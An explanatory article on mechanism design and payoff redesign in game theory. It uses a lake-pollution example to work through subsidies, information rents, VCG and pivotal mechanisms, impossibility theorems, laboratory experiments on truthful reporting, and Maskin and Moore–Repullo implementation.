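# Redesigning the payoffs of a game when the players' utilities are public and when they are private

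## What a designer must know to change a game's payoffs

Payoff redesign means adding payments or taxes to a game that people already play, so that they choose differently. The players and their available actions stay the same, and only the consequences change. In game theory, a game is any situation in which several people choose and each person's result depends on everyone's choices, such as firms setting prices or drivers picking roads. The outside party who adds the payments is called the designer here, and a principal, planner, mediator or interested party elsewhere in the literature. Examples of designers include a mayor who charges drivers to enter the city centre and a manager who offers a bonus for a task that staff had been leaving to each other.

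How much the designer has to pay depends on what the players want, and much of the theory assumes that the designer knows this exactly. Since the 1960s, economists have also studied what a designer can do without exact knowledge. A very small game shows where the difficulty comes from.

### A game and a payment

Ana and Ben farm on opposite shores of a lake. Each can treat the run-off from their fields or let it drain into the lake untreated. Treating it lowers the farmer's own payoff by 3 and raises the neighbour's by 6. The table gives both payoffs for each pair of choices, with Ana's first.

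| | Ben treats | Ben does not treat |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana treats** | 3, 3 | −3, 6 |
| **Ana does not treat** | 6, −3 | 0, 0 |

A game consists of a set of players and, for each player $i$, a set of actions and a utility function $U_i$. An action profile $x$ lists one action for every player, and $U_i(x)$ is player $i$'s utility from $x$. Utility is measured in money, so receiving a payment of 1 raises a player's utility by 1.

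Let $x_{-i}$ be the actions of everyone except $i$. A profile $x$ is a Nash equilibrium if no player gains by deviating alone, that is, if $U_i(a_i, x_{-i}) \le U_i(x)$ for every player $i$ and every alternative action $a_i$. An action $x_i$ is a dominant strategy for player $i$ if this inequality holds for every $a_i$ and every possible $x_{-i}$, so the player need not guess what the others will do. Not treating is dominant for Ana because it gives her 6 instead of 3 if Ben treats, and 0 instead of −3 if he does not. The same holds for Ben, so each ends with 0, although each would have had 3 if both had treated. Games with this structure are called prisoner's dilemmas, and treating is usually called cooperating and not treating defecting.

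Now let the designer promise a payment $p$ to any farmer who treats. If Ben treats, Ana compares $3 + p$ with 6. If he does not, she compares $-3 + p$ with 0. Both comparisons come out in favour of treating once $p$ reaches 3. At exactly 3 she is indifferent, which is enough for the definition above. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, a paper whose first version dates from 2003, use a stricter one, under which a dominant strategy must also do strictly better in at least one case; a cent more than 3 satisfies that too. (From here on, an indifferent farmer treats.)

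To calculate this payment, the designer needed only one fact about Ana, that she gains 3 by defecting. Ben's treatment is worth 6 to her, but this doesn't affect the payment because her own choice doesn't change whether Ben treats.

### The hidden gain

Suppose treatment costs vary with soil and equipment, and instead of a known cost of 3, the designer knows only that each farmer's cost, $g$, lies between 1 and 5. A farmer who does not treat saves $g$, so $g$ is the gain from defecting. The game is a prisoner's dilemma for every value in this range, since each farmer gets $6 - g$ if both treat and 0 if neither does.

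A promise of 2 persuades a farmer whose gain is 1.5 to treat, but not one whose gain is 4. A promise of 5 persuades every farmer, but a farmer whose gain is 1 would have treated for 1 and so receives 4 more than necessary. Economists call this excess an information rent. The designer must leave it to the player because the player knows its own utility function and the designer does not.

The designer cannot avoid this by paying each farmer his own price. Monderer and Tennenholtz point out that if a party sees only the players' actions, and the available actions don't depend on the players' private information, the party has to use the same payment rule for every game that might be in progress.

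A designer that knows how likely the various gains are can choose the payment with the best expected result, though it will still overpay some farmers and offer others too little. Suppose all gains between 1 and 5 are equally likely, and the designer values each farmer's treatment at 6 and pays out of its own pocket. A payment $p$ between 1 and 5 then persuades a share $(p-1)/4$ of farmers to treat and leaves the designer $6 - p$ on each, so it expects to net $(6-p)(p-1)/4$ per farmer. This is 1 at both $p = 2$ and $p = 5$, and it is highest at $p = 3.5$, where five farmers in eight treat and the designer nets about 1.56. A designer who knew each farmer's gain would pay exactly that much, see every farmer treat, and net 3 on average. In this example, a designer who knows only the odds nets little more than half as much, even with the best choice of payment.

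### Who knows what

In the simplest case, shown in the table, the designer knows the players' utilities and only has to calculate the cost. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the least total payment for a single target outcome is the sum, over players, of the most each could gain by deviating alone from the target. For the two farmers, this is 6. The players may know less than the designer. In *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (2021), the designer knows every player's original losses, while the players don't know them at the start and each sees only its own loss after every round.

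The problem changes if Ana and Ben know each other's costs but the designer knows neither. Researchers call this complete information, meaning complete among the players. Moore and Repullo (1988) give the example of a manager who designs an incentive scheme for a team without knowing the conditions they work in, which the employees all know. In *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, Serrano (2003) describes a home owner and a contractor who both know how many days the plumber failed to turn up, though no court could establish it.

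In the remaining case, Ana knows only her own cost and Ben only his. This is incomplete information, the usual assumption for auctions, where a bidder knows what a painting is worth to her but can only guess what it is worth to the other bidders.

If the designer merely posts a price for treating, it makes no difference whether the neighbours know each other's costs. Either way, the price of 2 fails with the same farmers and the price of 5 overpays the same ones. Their knowledge matters when the designer can ask questions. If Ben knows Ana's cost, he can contradict what she says about it, and the designer can base rewards on that. If he does not know it, only Ana can report her cost.

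### Types and prior beliefs

A player who does not know the others' utilities still has to form beliefs about them, and for a long time this made such games very hard to analyse. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, described the difficulty as an infinite regress. The same regress arises in the lake example when the payment depends on both farmers. Suppose the designer offers each farmer 10, payable only if both treat, and treating costs Ana 4. She gains by treating if she thinks the chance that Ben treats is above 0.4. Her estimate of that chance depends on what she believes about his cost and on what she believes he believes about hers. Ben is making the same calculation, so the chain of beliefs about beliefs never ends.

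Harsanyi solved this problem by making the uncertainty part of the game. Before anyone acts, a lottery draws each player's type, the private information that determines which of the possible utility functions the player has. Each player learns only their own type, but all of them know the odds of the lottery. The game then has fully specified rules, with some chance moves that each player has not seen, so the ordinary tools of game theory apply. A strategy specifies an action for each type the player might have. In the lake example, the type is $g$. Everyone can know that Ana's utility is 6 if Ben treats, minus $g$ if she treats, but the others don't know the value of $g$. The dissertation chapter *Mechanism Design* sets up its models in the same way, with the form of the utility function common knowledge and the type private.

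The shared odds are called the common prior. Manea's *Bayesian Games* writes it as a single distribution $\pi$ over payoff parameters and types. A player of type $t_i$ has the belief $\pi(\cdot \mid t_i)$, which is $\pi$ updated on the player's own type. Two players may therefore hold different beliefs, but only because they have different information.

This is a strong assumption, and errors in the prior carry over to any result that rests on it. The payment of 3.5 was best for a designer who thought all gains between 1 and 5 equally likely, but if every farmer on the lake in fact has a gain of 4, nobody treats. Monderer and Tennenholtz leave probabilities out of their analysis of private information for a related reason: they want to assume as little as possible about the setting. Without probabilities, however, the only payment sure to work on the lake is 5. When a payment makes an action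 dominant, the players' beliefs about each other no longer matter, and neither do their beliefs about those beliefs, so Ana doesn't need to think about Ben if she is offered 5 for treating.

### Seeing, promising and taxing

The designer can pay farmers for treating only if it sees who treats. Suppose instead that it can only test the water, that the test shows how many farmers treated but not which ones, and that treating again costs each farmer a known 3. The designer can still make treating dominant by promising each farmer 6 if both treat and 3 if only one does. Ana then adds 3 to her own payment by treating, whatever Ben does. But the total bill for the same result doubles from 6 to 12. If the test shows only whether the lake is wholly clean, no payment makes treating dominant. Once Ben lets his run-off drain, the water is dirty whatever Ana does, so the designer cannot reward her for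 treating. A large enough bonus for clean water makes joint treatment a Nash equilibrium, but joint neglect remains one too.

Serrano makes a similar point about contracts, which must rest on facts that an outside court could verify. Players who randomise cause a subtler problem, because the designer sees their actions but not the probabilities behind them.

The players must also believe the promise. If Ana thinks there is a 50% chance that the designer will pay, an offer of 3 is worth only 1.5 to her, so the designer must offer her 6 instead. In Monderer and Tennenholtz's model, reliability is the designer's only source of power. The designer cannot forbid actions, compel them, or collect money.

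*Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* does not impose that last restriction, so its designer may use taxes as well as subsidies. If the designer on the lake could also charge 5 to any farmer who does not treat, treating would be dominant for every gain from 1 to 5, both farmers would treat, and no money would change hands. The information rent would disappear without the designer learning anything about either farmer, so the rent in the earlier example came from the ban on taxes as much as from the designer's ignorance.

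Taxes must be compulsory, though. If the scheme were voluntary, Ana would prefer to stay out while Ben joined, since she would enjoy his clean water and keep her $g$. For this reason, *Mechanism Design* places participation constraints on any rules people are free to decline, so that no player expects to end up worse off by taking part. The chapter's example is a bidder who would not come to an auction if the auctioneer billed losers for a large sum.

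### An existing game and a new one

Most economic theory about private utilities comes from mechanism design, where the designer chooses the messages or actions available to each player and the outcome that follows from each combination. The designer could create an auction, for example, or a form on which farmers state their costs. In payoff redesign, the action sets and original utilities are fixed. The designer can only add a payment $V_i(x)$ to player $i$ when the players choose $x$, so player $i$ now maximises $U_i(x) + V_i(x)$. Monderer and Tennenholtz have in mind a network manager who cannot alter the communication protocol, or a broker who has no say in how an auctioneer sells.

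This handicaps a designer who lacks information. Ana can treat or not treat, and neither action lets her report that her cost is 4. To ask her, the designer must add a stage at which players can answer, and it is then doing mechanism design on top of the old game.

Knowing the utilities also helps a designer less when it can only offer payments than when it can impose an outcome. In his Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design*, Maskin (2007) observes that a government that knew the best choice of public goods could pass a law requiring it, which would make the design problem trivial. A designer limited to payments cannot do that, so even if it knows that both farmers should treat, it still needs 6 to fund the payments.

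### The price and the target

When the lake farmers' gains were between 1 and 5, the only thing the designer didn't know was the payment needed to move each farmer. A farmer who treats the run-off gives the neighbour 6 and gives up at most 5, so the total is highest when both farmers treat, whatever their gains. If gains can be as high as 8, the designer no longer knows which outcome is best. A farmer with a gain of 8 who treats gives up 8 to provide 6, so a designer who cares about the total should want that farmer to leave the run-off untreated.

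Maskin gives a similar example without payments. An energy authority must choose one fuel for two consumers, and wants one that each ranks first or second. That fuel is oil if the consumers care mostly about the present, and gas if they care mostly about the future. The consumers know which they care about more, but the authority does not, so it cannot tell which fuel meets its goal.

With payments, the designer can sometimes achieve the best total without learning any farmer's $g$. It offers each farmer 6 for treating, exactly what treatment is worth to the neighbour. Farmers whose $g$ is below 6 accept, those whose $g$ is above 6 refuse, and each choice is best for the total. The designer does have to know the 6, however, which cancelled out when the only question was how to change Ana's choice. That number comes from Ben's utility function and may be as private as the rest. *An Optimization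 and Control Theoretic Approach to Noncooperative Game Design* (2010) notes that a designer who aims at the social optimum often needs accurate information from the users, and assumes that they are honest or take prices as given. But Ben has a reason to do neither. If the designer pays Ana whatever he says clean water is worth to him, and he bears none of the cost, he does best to name a high figure. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism removes this incentive by charging each player the loss that its report causes the others.

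## Asking players to report their utilities, from 1920

Economists proposed charging people for the harm they cause long before anyone had a way to find out how large the harm was. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), Pigou argued that industrialists care only about the private net product of their activities, the part that comes back to them. When this differs from the product to society as a whole, self-interest puts resources in the wrong places. According to the HET Website, a reference work on the history of economic thought, Pigou also originated the idea that governments can correct the difference with taxes and subsidies. Road tolls are a familiar example.

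### The damage at the optimum

Suppose that Ana can treat any part of her run-off. Draining $x$ tonnes untreated saves her $12x - x^2$ and costs Ben $x^2/2$. Without a tax, she drains 6 tonnes, which saves her the most. The total for both farmers is highest at 4 tonnes, where draining slightly more would save Ana 4 per tonne and cost Ben 4 per tonne. A tax of 4 per tonne therefore leads her to drain 4 tonnes.

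To find this rate, the designer must know the damage from the last tonne at the optimum, which the lake has not yet reached. If the designer measures the damage today, when Ana drains 6 tonnes, the last tonne costs Ben 6. A tax of 6 makes her cut back to 3 tonnes, which is too few. To calculate the correct rate of 4 in advance, the designer needs to know both Ana's savings and Ben's losses at amounts nobody has tried. Saijo (2004), in *Design Science*, raised a related objection to a Japanese carbon tax. Nobody knew which rate would bring emissions down to the Kyoto target, and parliament would have to approve any correction.

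The designer doesn't need Ana's half of this information. If it bills her for Ben's whole loss, $x^2/2$, instead of a fixed rate per tonne, she weighs that loss against her own savings and chooses 4 tonnes herself. But if Ben supplies the figures, he again has a reason to exaggerate. If he claims to lose $x^2$, twice his real loss, Ana cuts back to 3 tonnes and his real loss falls from 8 to 4.5.

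### Charging for the effect of a report

Vickrey (1961) solved this problem for auctions. In his auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid determines whether she wins but not the price she pays, so bidding her true valuation is a dominant strategy, as Chung and Ely (2019) note in *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions*. Clarke (1971) applied the same idea to public goods, which many people enjoy at once, and Groves (1973) applied it to teams.

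In general form, let $v_i(k)$ be player $i$'s utility from outcome $k$, before any payment, and let $\hat v_i$ be the utility function that the player reports. The designer picks the outcome $k^*$ with the highest reported total, $\sum_j \hat v_j(k)$. Player $i$ then receives the transfer

$$t_i = \sum_{j \ne i} \hat v_j(k^*) - \max_k \sum_{j \ne i} \hat v_j(k).$$

The first term is what the players other than $i$ get, and the second is the most they could have got if $i$'s report were ignored. The transfer is therefore zero or negative, and its size is the loss that $i$'s report causes the others.

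Truthful reporting is a dominant strategy. Player $i$'s payoff is $v_i(k^*) + \sum_{j \ne i} \hat v_j(k^*)$, minus a term that its own report cannot change. If it reports truthfully, the designer picks the outcome that maximises this sum, so no other report can give it a higher payoff. This holds whether or not the other players are honest.

In Groves's version, the designer may replace the second term with any amount $h_i(\hat v_{-i})$ that depends only on the others' reports. Saijo and Yamato (2007), in *セキュア遂行* (Secure Implementation), restate a theorem that several economists established in the 1970s. If the range of possible utility functions is wide enough, only rules of this form always choose the outcome with the highest total and make truthful reporting a dominant strategy.

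### Three farmers and a treatment plant

A third farmer, Cara, joins Ana and Ben. The three are considering a shared treatment plant that costs 30, and each would pay 10. The designer asks each farmer to report a net value, which is the plant's worth to that farmer minus the 10, and builds the plant if the reported net values add up to zero or more.

| | Worth of plant | Net value | Others' net total | Charge | Final utility |
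|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | 22 | 12 | −8 | 8 | 4 |
| **Ben** | 5 | −5 | 9 | 0 | −5 |
| **Cara** | 7 | −3 | 7 | 0 | −3 |

The net values add up to 4, so the designer builds the plant. Without Ana, the plant would not go ahead and Ben and Cara would together be 8 better off, so she pays 8. Neither Ben nor Cara changes the decision, so they pay nothing.

Ben would rather have no plant, and he can stop it by reporting −10 instead of −5, which brings the total to −1. He would avoid a loss of 5 but owe 9, because his report would deprive the other two of a plant worth 9 to them. Ana also gains nothing by understating her value. If she reports 9, she still pays 8, because the charge depends only on Ben's and Cara's reports. If she reports 7, the plant isn't built and she loses the 4 she would have gained.

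Two farmers who lie together can succeed, however. If Ben and Cara each report −15, they block the plant, and neither pays anything, because the other's report alone would have blocked it. *The Pivotal Mechanism Revisited* describes an experiment on such collusion, in which all subjects knew one another's preferences. Subgroups with a common interest hardly colluded without communication, even with experience. When their members could talk, they did collude, and more so over time.

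### The revelation principle

Gibbard (1973) showed that if the aim is to give every player a dominant strategy, no procedure can achieve more than a form that asks players for their types. Suppose that a more elaborate procedure, such as an auction with rising prices or several rounds of bargaining, gives every type of player a dominant strategy. The designer can instead ask each player for its type and carry out that type's strategy on the player's behalf. If a player could gain by misstating its type, it could also have gained in the original procedure by acting as another type, so its strategy there would not have been dominant. This result is the revelation principle. The same argument applies to Bayesian Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy is its best on average, given its beliefs about the others' types.

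The principle is most useful for proving impossibility, since a theorist who has ruled out every truthful form has also ruled out every other procedure. It is a poor guide to choosing a procedure. A truthful form may also have equilibria in which people lie. Ben and Cara's joint lie is one, because neither gains by returning to the truth alone. Players may also fail to see that honesty is best for them. Saijo adds that a complete account of someone's preferences can have infinitely many dimensions, so nobody could communicate it without effort. The argument also depends on the designer keeping to the rules after learning everyone's type.

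### What honest answers cost

Without money, it is almost impossible to ensure that players report truthfully. Gibbard (1973) and Satterthwaite (1975) studied rules that use no chance to choose an outcome for a finite group whose members may rank the outcomes in any order. They proved that if such a rule can produce at least three outcomes and reporting truthfully is always a dominant strategy for every member, then one member is a dictator, who always gets her favorite of the outcomes the rule can produce.

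The case of two players, Ana and Ben, and three plans for the lake, $a$, $b$ and $c$, shows why. For each report Ben might make, Ana has a menu of plans that she can bring about by her own report. If telling the truth is dominant for her, she gets her favourite plan on that menu. Ben's reported favourite is always on it, because a plan that both players name must win. If the menu never contains anything else, Ben is the dictator, and if it always contains all three plans, Ana is. Now suppose that Ben ranks the plans $a$, $c$, $b$ from best to worst and that Ana's menu is $a$ and $b$. If she ranks them $c$, $b$, $a$, she gets $b$, which Ben likes least. If he had claimed to like $c$ best, both would have named $c$ and he would have got his second choice, so telling the truth is not dominant for him. Under every other rule that makes neither player a dictator, a player can sometimes gain from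 a similar lie.

The theorem fails if the designer can rule out some rankings in advance. For example, preferences are single-peaked if everyone has an ideal water level and likes other levels less the further they are from it. Choosing the median of the reported ideals then makes reporting truthfully a dominant strategy. Money also restricts preferences, because every player's utility rises one for one with it.

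With money, the difficulty is balancing the budget. If the farmers equally shared the 8 that Ana pays for the plant, Ben could gain by reporting −8 instead of −5. The plant would still go ahead, but Ana's charge would rise to 11 and Ben's share would grow from 2.67 to 3.67. *Incentives in Public Decision Making* (Green and Laffont, 1979) proves that if utility is linear in money and the players' values can vary freely, no rule, whatever refunds it uses, can make truth dominant, always choose the best outcome, and always have payments that add up to zero.

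For two players with net values $v_1$ and $v_2$ for a project, the proof is short. The right decision adds $W = \max(v_1 + v_2, 0)$ to their total utility. Any rule that meets the other two conditions has Groves's form, so the two transfers add up to $W + h_1(v_2) + h_2(v_1)$. For this to be zero in every case, $W$ must be the sum of a function of $v_1$ and a function of $v_2$. Raising $v_1$ from −1 to 1 would then increase $W$ by the same amount whatever $v_2$ is. But it increases $W$ by 2 if $v_2$ is 1, and by nothing if $v_2$ is −1.

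The money lost in this way can exceed the benefit of the right decision. The plant is worth 4 more to the farmers than it costs, but they pay 8 to reach the decision. As a group, they end up 4 worse off than they would be without the plant, unless the 8 benefits them in some other way.

A designer with a reliable common prior can balance the budget by no longer requiring truth to be a dominant strategy. In a rule due to Arrow, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, each player receives the average benefit that its report brings the others, which the designer calculates from the prior instead of from the others' actual reports. Since the others' reports don't change this payment, they can fund it without affecting their own incentives. Telling the truth is then best on average, provided the others are truthful and the prior is correct.

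Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) added the condition that nobody who knows their own type should expect to lose by taking part. Their theorem is about a buyer and a seller, and in the lake example Ben might pay Ana to treat her run-off so that he gets clean water. Suppose her cost and his value are independent, each can lie anywhere between 0 and 10, and each farmer knows only their own figure. The two should trade exactly when Ben's value is higher than Ana's cost. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no rule achieves this with voluntary participation and no outside money, even if telling the truth only has to be each farmer's best choice on average over the other's possible figures.

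Under the VCG mechanism, the buyer pays less than the seller receives. If Ana's cost is 4 and Ben's value is 6, Ben pays 4, the lowest value he could have reported and still got the water. Ana receives 6, the highest cost she could have reported and still sold it. Each gains 2, but the trade creates only 2 in total, so somebody else has to provide the other 2. Other payment rules do no better on average. If truthful reporting is optimal and trade takes place whenever the value exceeds the cost, the differences in expected utility between a player's types are fixed, so the designer can only lower that utility by the same amount for every type. But a buyer with value 0 and a seller with cost 10 gain nothing from trade, so they would refuse to take part if their utility were any lower. If all values and costs between 0 and 10 are equally likely, the shortfall averages about 1.67 per pair.

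The problem arises only when the possible values and costs overlap. If the designer knew that Ben's value was above 7 and Ana's cost below 5, both would always gain from trading at a fixed price of 6. It also matters when players choose the rule. Hoffmann and Renes let laboratory subjects choose between decision rules both before and after they learned how a project would affect them. Beforehand, a subject should prefer the more efficient rule, but afterwards anyone the project would hurt has a reason to keep the status quo.

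### A designer who can only pay

Suppose the designer in the lake example cannot tax. It can still pay Ana the 6 that clean water is worth to Ben, but it cannot collect the 4 from him, so nothing stops him from exaggerating how much he values clean water.

The designer can avoid this by promising Ben a bonus of 10, instead of charging him, and subtracting Ana's reported cost if his report leads her to treat. His incentives are the same as under the tax, since Groves's form allows any extra amount that does not depend on his own report. With a cost of 4 and a value of 6, the designer now pays 6 to Ana and 6 to Ben, or 12 for an exchange that creates 2. If Ana's cost is too high for her to treat, Ben still collects his 10. The designer also has to know an upper limit on Ana's cost, here 10, to guarantee that the subtraction never turns the bonus into a tax.

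In the plant example, moreover, the designer decides whether to build. In payoff redesign the players carry out the actions themselves, so it isn't enough to learn the best outcome from their reports; the payments must also make each player want to do its part. For Ana this is easy, because she receives 6 for something that costs her 4. It is harder when several players must act and the best action for each depends on what the others do. (A VCG auction can itself be the existing game, to which an outsider then adds payments.)

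### Truth in the laboratory

The yes-or-no version of Clarke's rule, the one used for the plant, is called the pivotal mechanism, and people did badly with it in experiments. Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000), in *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, tested it directly by describing the rules to groups of 5 or 10 people, each of whom knew only their own value. Fewer than 10% of the bids were truthful, according to Homma, Wakayama and colleagues (2017), in *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism*. Attiyeh and his co-authors could not explain how far subjects departed from the truth, and concluded that "we do not believe that the pivot mechanism warrants further practical consideration".

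Mori and Kawagoe (2001) suggested that players lie because they don't see that truth is the best policy. Truth is never worse than a lie under the pivotal mechanism, but in any particular situation some lie does equally well. Ana, for example, gets the same result from any report above 8. A player has to compare all the situations that might arise to see the advantage of truth. Mori and Kawagoe tested this by varying what their subjects could learn about the payoffs. The lies became smaller when each subject played with a variety of true values. Homma and colleagues report that the share of truthful bids rose from 16% to 47% when subjects had detailed payoff tables, which still left most bids untruthful.

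Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007) saw a further problem, which is that such mechanisms have many Nash equilibria and some lead to the wrong outcome. They called a rule secure if every Nash equilibrium leads to the same outcome as truthful reports. Saijo and Yamato explain that this requires a condition in addition to dominance. If both players lie and neither would do better by switching to the truth while the other keeps lying, their reports must lead to the same outcome as two honest reports. The pivotal mechanism does not satisfy this condition.

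*Secure Implementation Experiments* (Cason, Saijo and colleagues, 2006) compared the pivotal mechanism with a secure one. According to Saijo and Yamato, two of the experimenters, each mechanism had two sessions of 20 people, one in Tokyo and one at Purdue University in Indiana, and subjects met a different partner in each of 8 or 10 rounds. To avoid confusion, the experimenters did not explain the rules and handed out only payoff tables with 25 numbered choices for each player.

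In the pivotal sessions, the project was worth −6 to one player and 8 to the other, so it should have gone ahead. Of the 625 possible pairs of choices, 327 were Nash equilibria, and 165 of those left the project unbuilt. In the secure sessions, the players chose the level of a public good. Their ideal levels were 12 and 17. The designer set the level halfway between their reports, and the transfers followed Groves's rule. Apart from rounding in the tables, a player who misreports their ideal level by $a$ loses $a^2/2$ whatever the other player does.

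Both players chose dominant strategies in 90 of 180 pairs (50%) under the pivotal mechanism and in 146 of 180 (81%) under the secure one. This fits the prediction that secure rules work better, but bad equilibria account for little of the pivotal mechanism's failure, since only one pair ended in a bad equilibrium. Another 60 pairs were in equilibria that still produced the project, and the remaining 29 were not in equilibrium and did not get the project.

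A later experiment suggests that subjects had trouble learning from the payoffs. In *適合的学習過程の下でのピボタル・メカニズムの真実表明誘発性能*, Soyama and Mori (2009) had each subject play 18 rounds against a computer. Both chose from reports of 50, 70 and 90, the computer at random, and the true value was always 70. In one version, the group decided whether to carry out a project of fixed size, while in the other, the reports determined the size. Subjects heard the rules but received no payoff tables.

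With a fixed project, overstating often did not reduce a subject's payoff. In the low-cost sessions, a report of 90 earned as much as the truth whenever the computer chose 70 or 90. With a project of variable size, every lie reduced the payoff in every round. Subjects were about equally truthful in both versions in the first nine rounds, at 49.2% and 45.5%. In the last nine, the rate rose to only 57.8% with the fixed project, but to 85.9% with the variable one. The computer did not react to the subjects, so they cannot have been settling into a bad equilibrium with it. The versions differed in how clearly each round's payoff showed subjects that lying was a mistake. Subjects seem to have learned little from the instructions alone in either version. In an earlier experiment with the fixed project, where 64.1% of reports were truthful, Soyama and Mori found that a number of subjects had apparently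 left the Clarke tax out of their calculations.

The verdict of Attiyeh and his co-authors therefore seems too sweeping. Homma and colleagues cite an experiment by Healy (2006) in which groups of five chose the level of a public good, and each member knew only their own preferences. VCG was the most efficient of the five mechanisms Healy compared.

Their experiment compared the pivotal mechanism with voluntary contributions, a much simpler rule for a yes-or-no project. Each player offers a contribution, and everyone gets their money back if the offers don't cover the cost. When players knew only their own values, the pivotal mechanism led to the right decision more often, but it also left someone worse off than before more often. When both players knew each other's values, the two rules were about equally good at reaching the right decision, but voluntary contributions left the players with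 more of the gains. Voluntary contributions don't require anyone to tell the designer the truth, but the players must know enough about each other to judge what to offer.

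## When the players know one another's utilities but the designer does not, from 1977

Neighbours often know things about each other that no authority knows. When Ana and Ben know each other's treatment costs, the designer's simplest scheme is to ask each farmer for both costs, act on the reports if they match, and fine both farmers heavily if they don't. Honest answers are then a Nash equilibrium, because a farmer who lies alone triggers the fine. But as Moore and Repullo point out, every lie that all the players tell together is an equilibrium for the same reason. If treatment costs 2 and the designer pays whatever cost the farmers report, both would rather report 5. With mutual knowledge, the designer can easily make honesty an equilibrium but has difficulty eliminating the dishonest ones.

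### A game with one equilibrium

Maskin's energy authority wants a fuel that both consumers rank first or second, and it can get one with a very small game. Suppose the consumers rank the fuels as follows, from best to worst.

| | Consumer 1 | Consumer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Present matters more** | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, oil, coal, gas |
| **Future matters more** | nuclear, gas, coal, oil | oil, gas, coal, nuclear |

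The authority lets consumer 1 choose a row and consumer 2 a column, and supplies the fuel in the cell where they meet.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | oil | coal |
| **Bottom** | nuclear | gas |

If the present matters more, oil is the only equilibrium. Consumer 1 could only change the outcome to nuclear power, which he likes least, and consumer 2 could only change it to coal, which she likes less than oil. In every other cell, someone gains by moving. If the future matters more, the same reasoning shows that gas is the only equilibrium. The authority therefore gets the right fuel in both cases without knowing which one holds.

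### Maskin's condition

In 1977 Maskin asked which goals a designer can reach in this way, in a paper that appeared in print much later as *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (1999). Let $\theta$ be a state, meaning a full list of the players' utility functions, and let $f$ be a rule that names the outcome the designer wants in each state. The rule is Maskin monotonic if it keeps an outcome whenever that outcome has not fallen in anybody's ranking. Formally, let $a = f(\theta)$ and suppose that for every player $i$ and every outcome $b$,

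$$u_i(a;\theta) \ge u_i(b;\theta) \;\Rightarrow\; u_i(a;\theta') \ge u_i(b;\theta').$$

Then $f(\theta')$ must also be $a$.

No game can make all its Nash equilibria match a rule that violates this condition. Suppose the players reach $a$ in equilibrium in state $\theta$. Then nobody can get anything better by changing only their own action. If $a$ has not fallen in anyone's ranking in state $\theta'$, that remains true, so the same actions are an equilibrium there and lead to $a$ again. The authority's rule satisfies the condition because oil drops to the bottom of consumer 1's ranking when the future matters more.

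Many rules that involve money fail monotonicity. Moore and Repullo's example is a bridge. Suppose it costs 8 and each of ten households values it at 1, so they build it and pay 0.8 each. Now the first household's value rises to 100. That household prefers building on the old terms to not building by more than before, and its preferences among ways to split the cost have not changed. A monotonic rule must therefore keep the old terms, and cannot charge the household more because it benefits more. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, gives the more everyday example of firms that break the condition by paying higher wages to workers with better outside options.

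With three or more players, monotonicity is also almost sufficient. Maskin added a condition called no veto power, which requires choosing any outcome that is, in the words of the economists Doghmi and Ziad, "ranked at the top for all agents except one". When at least three people each want more money for themselves, no outcome is the favourite of all but one, so the condition is automatically met.

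In Maskin's construction, each player reports everyone's utilities, names an outcome and writes down a whole number. If all the players report the same utilities and name the outcome that the rule picks for them, the designer implements that outcome. If exactly one player dissents, she may ask for a different outcome $b$, but she gets it only if $b$ is no better for her than the outcome the others named, according to the utility function they reported for her. In every other case, whoever wrote the highest number picks the outcome.

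If the others are telling the truth, a dissenter can only get outcomes she likes no better than the agreed one, so she has no reason to dissent. If everyone agrees on a false state and this leads to the wrong outcome, monotonicity guarantees that some player can profitably object. She can ask for an outcome $b$ that she truly prefers but would not prefer if the others' report about her were correct, which makes her request credible. The contest over numbers prevents equilibria in which several players disagree, since each of them would want to name a higher number than the rest. With only two players, the designer cannot tell which one is the dissenter when they disagree, so two-player games need a different method.

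### Challenges in stages

In 1988 Moore and Repullo showed that a designer can reach many more goals if the players move in stages. They used subgame-perfect equilibrium, a stricter kind of equilibrium in which no player relies on a threat they would have no reason to carry out when the time came. One finds it by working backwards from the last stage.

*Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) illustrates the idea with an example from Hart and Moore. A seller has a good that is worth either 14 or 10 to a buyer. Both know the value, but no court does, and they want the buyer to pay the true value. This goal is not monotonic. It requires a sale at 10 when the good is worth 10. That sale is no less attractive to either side when the good is worth 14, but the goal then requires a price of 14.

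The buyer first announces "high" or "low". If he announces "high", he pays 14. If he announces "low" and the seller accepts, he pays 10. If she challenges it, the buyer pays a fine of 9 and may then buy the good for 6. If he buys it, the seller receives both the fine and the 6. If he refuses, the seller also pays a fine of 9, and a coin toss decides who gets the good. The table lists the buyer's result first and then the seller's, counting an even chance of getting the good as half its value.

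| | Good worth 14 | Good worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **"High"** | 0, 14 | −4, 14 |
| **"Low", no challenge** | 4, 10 | 0, 10 |
| **"Low", challenge, buyer accepts** | −1, 15 | −5, 15 |
| **"Low", challenge, buyer refuses** | −2, −2 | −4, −4 |

If the good is worth 14, a challenged buyer accepts the offer at 6, because −1 is better than −2. The seller therefore gains by challenging a lie, so the buyer does better to say "high" at the start. If the good is worth 10, a challenged buyer refuses the offer. Challenging a truthful "low" would therefore leave the seller with −4, so she doesn't do it.

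A lying buyer could still threaten to refuse the offer when the good is worth 14. If the seller believed him, she would not challenge, and the lie would be a Nash equilibrium. Subgame perfection rules out this equilibrium because he would lose 1 by carrying out the threat.

Moore and Repullo prove that with money or some other divisible good, a designer can reach any goal this way with three or more players, under mild conditions. With two players, the designer must also be able to destroy enough of that good as a punishment. Moore and Repullo offer their elaborate general mechanisms to show "what is possible, not what is realistic". But where utility is linear in money, a version of the challenge is enough. Each player in turn states their own utility function, and another player may contest it. Only one other player has to know each player's utility, and with three or more players the fines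 can go to someone outside the dispute, so no money leaves the group. The VCG mechanism doesn't require players to know one another's utilities, but it usually cannot keep the money in the group.

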